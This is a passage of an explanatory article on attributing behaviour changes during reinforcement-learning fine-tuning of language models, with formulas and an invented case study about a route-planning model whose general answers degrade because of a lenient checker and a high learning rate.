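Repeating a run without one component shows what that component does, but each repetition takes time. It would be faster to measure during the original run which parts of training were making a behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for this called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers focus mainly on misaligned traits and report verifying the framework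 across several training pipelines and models.

Rambling could be treated as a trait in the same way. The policy-gradient formula gives a simple example of how such an attribution can work. Let $m$ be the share of rollouts that ramble and $L=\log\frac{m}{1-m}$ its log-odds. If training could adjust the probability of every response independently, a small step of size $\eta$ would change $L$ by approximately

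$$\Delta L\approx\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{rambles}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{does not ramble}]\big)$$

If rambling rollouts have higher advantages on average, the reward is selecting for rambling. If the averages are equal but rambling becomes more common, the team should look for another cause, such as an entropy bonus or random drift.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to forecast behaviour from two quantities: how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in within-group standard deviations. Together, these predicted changes in behaviour better than the starting rate alone. Using measurements from before training and a learning constant fitted to a single run, the equation predicted whether different rewards would make a misbehaviour more or less common.

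A small advantage can make a rare behavior common over many training steps. Suppose 5% of rollouts ramble, their advantage is on average 0.3 higher than that of other rollouts, and the learning constant is 0.05 per step. The log-odds of rambling then rise by 0.015 per step. If the advantage stayed the same, 83% of rollouts would ramble after 300 steps.

These calculations use rollouts from the target task. To explain why advice about kettles got worse, a team would need to estimate how each part of the update affects those answers too. With $m$ now the share of rambling answers to general questions, the first-order approximation is

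$$\Delta m\approx\langle\nabla_\theta m,\Delta\theta_{\text{reward}}\rangle+\langle\nabla_\theta m,\Delta\theta_{\text{KL}}\rangle+\langle\nabla_\theta m,\Delta\theta_{\text{entropy}}\rangle+\langle\nabla_\theta m,\Delta\theta_{\text{decay}}\rangle$$

where each $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights due to one term. Optimisers such as AdamW don't add the terms up so neatly, and the approximation gets worse over many steps. Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing which component to remove first in a repeat run.

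### An invented case

In this invented example, a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model to plan delivery routes, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, a small KL penalty, an entropy bonus and weight decay. After 400 steps, success on new problems is stuck at 2%. Accuracy on 1,000 general questions has fallen from 71% to 58%, and many answers ramble.

The team first reruns the same evaluation on the original model, which scores 71%. Few of the trained model's answers reach the token limit, and the paired test shows a drop of between 10 and 16 points, so the degradation is real.

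The saved checkpoints show when it happened.

| Step | General accuracy | Success on new puzzles | Groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| 200 | 65% | 2% | 7% |
| 300 | 61% | 2% | 6% |
| 400 | 58% | 2% | 6% |

Mixed groups were rare from the start, so the damage didn't cause the shortage. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, 15% of groups would have been mixed. The successes must be concentrated on a few puzzles.

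A 2% success rate could also mean that the checker is rejecting good answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The team reads 50 rejected rollouts and finds that all are wrong. But 26 of 50 rewarded rollouts are also wrong, because the checker accepts some routes that miss a delivery. True success is therefore about 1%, and about half of the large positive advantages reinforce mistakes. Rambling rollouts have about the same average advantage as the others, so the reward doesn't seem to favour rambling.

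Next, the team shuffles the rewards within each group and runs three seeds. General accuracy ends at 60% on average, and puzzle success stays at 2%. Three seeds with the real reward, including the original run, average 59% and 2%. The model learned no more from the real reward than from the shuffled one, and most of the drop in general accuracy didn't depend on which rollouts were rewarded.

After training with a constant reward, the model's general accuracy is 70%, within the margin of error of the original model's. The KL, entropy and weight-decay terms therefore didn't cause the degradation on their own, which leaves noisy advantages as the most likely cause.

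The team then trains the original model on newly generated arithmetic with the same settings. Accuracy on the arithmetic rises from 45% to 88%, compared with 46% for a placebo, so the training code works. General accuracy still falls to 66%, so the learning rate may be too high even when the reward is good. When training starts from the degraded checkpoint, arithmetic accuracy reaches 86% in about the same number of steps, so the degraded model can still learn.

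Finally, the team corrects the checker and varies the learning rate and reward density separately. Adding easier puzzles raises the share of mixed groups to 55%. The runs at a quarter of the original learning rate last four times as long.

| | Original puzzles | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| Original learning rate | 1% success, 60% general accuracy | 15% success, 65% general accuracy |
| Quarter of the rate | 1% success, 67% general accuracy | 17% success, 70% general accuracy |

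The lower learning rate protects general answers but doesn't help the model solve the original puzzles. The easier puzzles let the model learn at either rate and also reduce the damage, as expected if much of it came from noise. In the original run, therefore, the reward carried almost no information and the learning rate was high enough for the resulting noise to harm the model.

The run with the lower rate and original puzzles would be poor evidence on its own that the rate is safe, because the model learned nothing. The run that added easier puzzles is better evidence, because its model learned the most and its general accuracy stayed within about a point of the original model's.

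The team restarts training from the original checkpoint with the corrected checker, the lower learning rate and the easier puzzles, adding harder ones as the success rate rises. It tests the model on general questions every 100 steps and stops training if accuracy falls by more than three percentage points. It doesn't need to run a recovery test on the damaged model because that model had gained nothing worth keeping.
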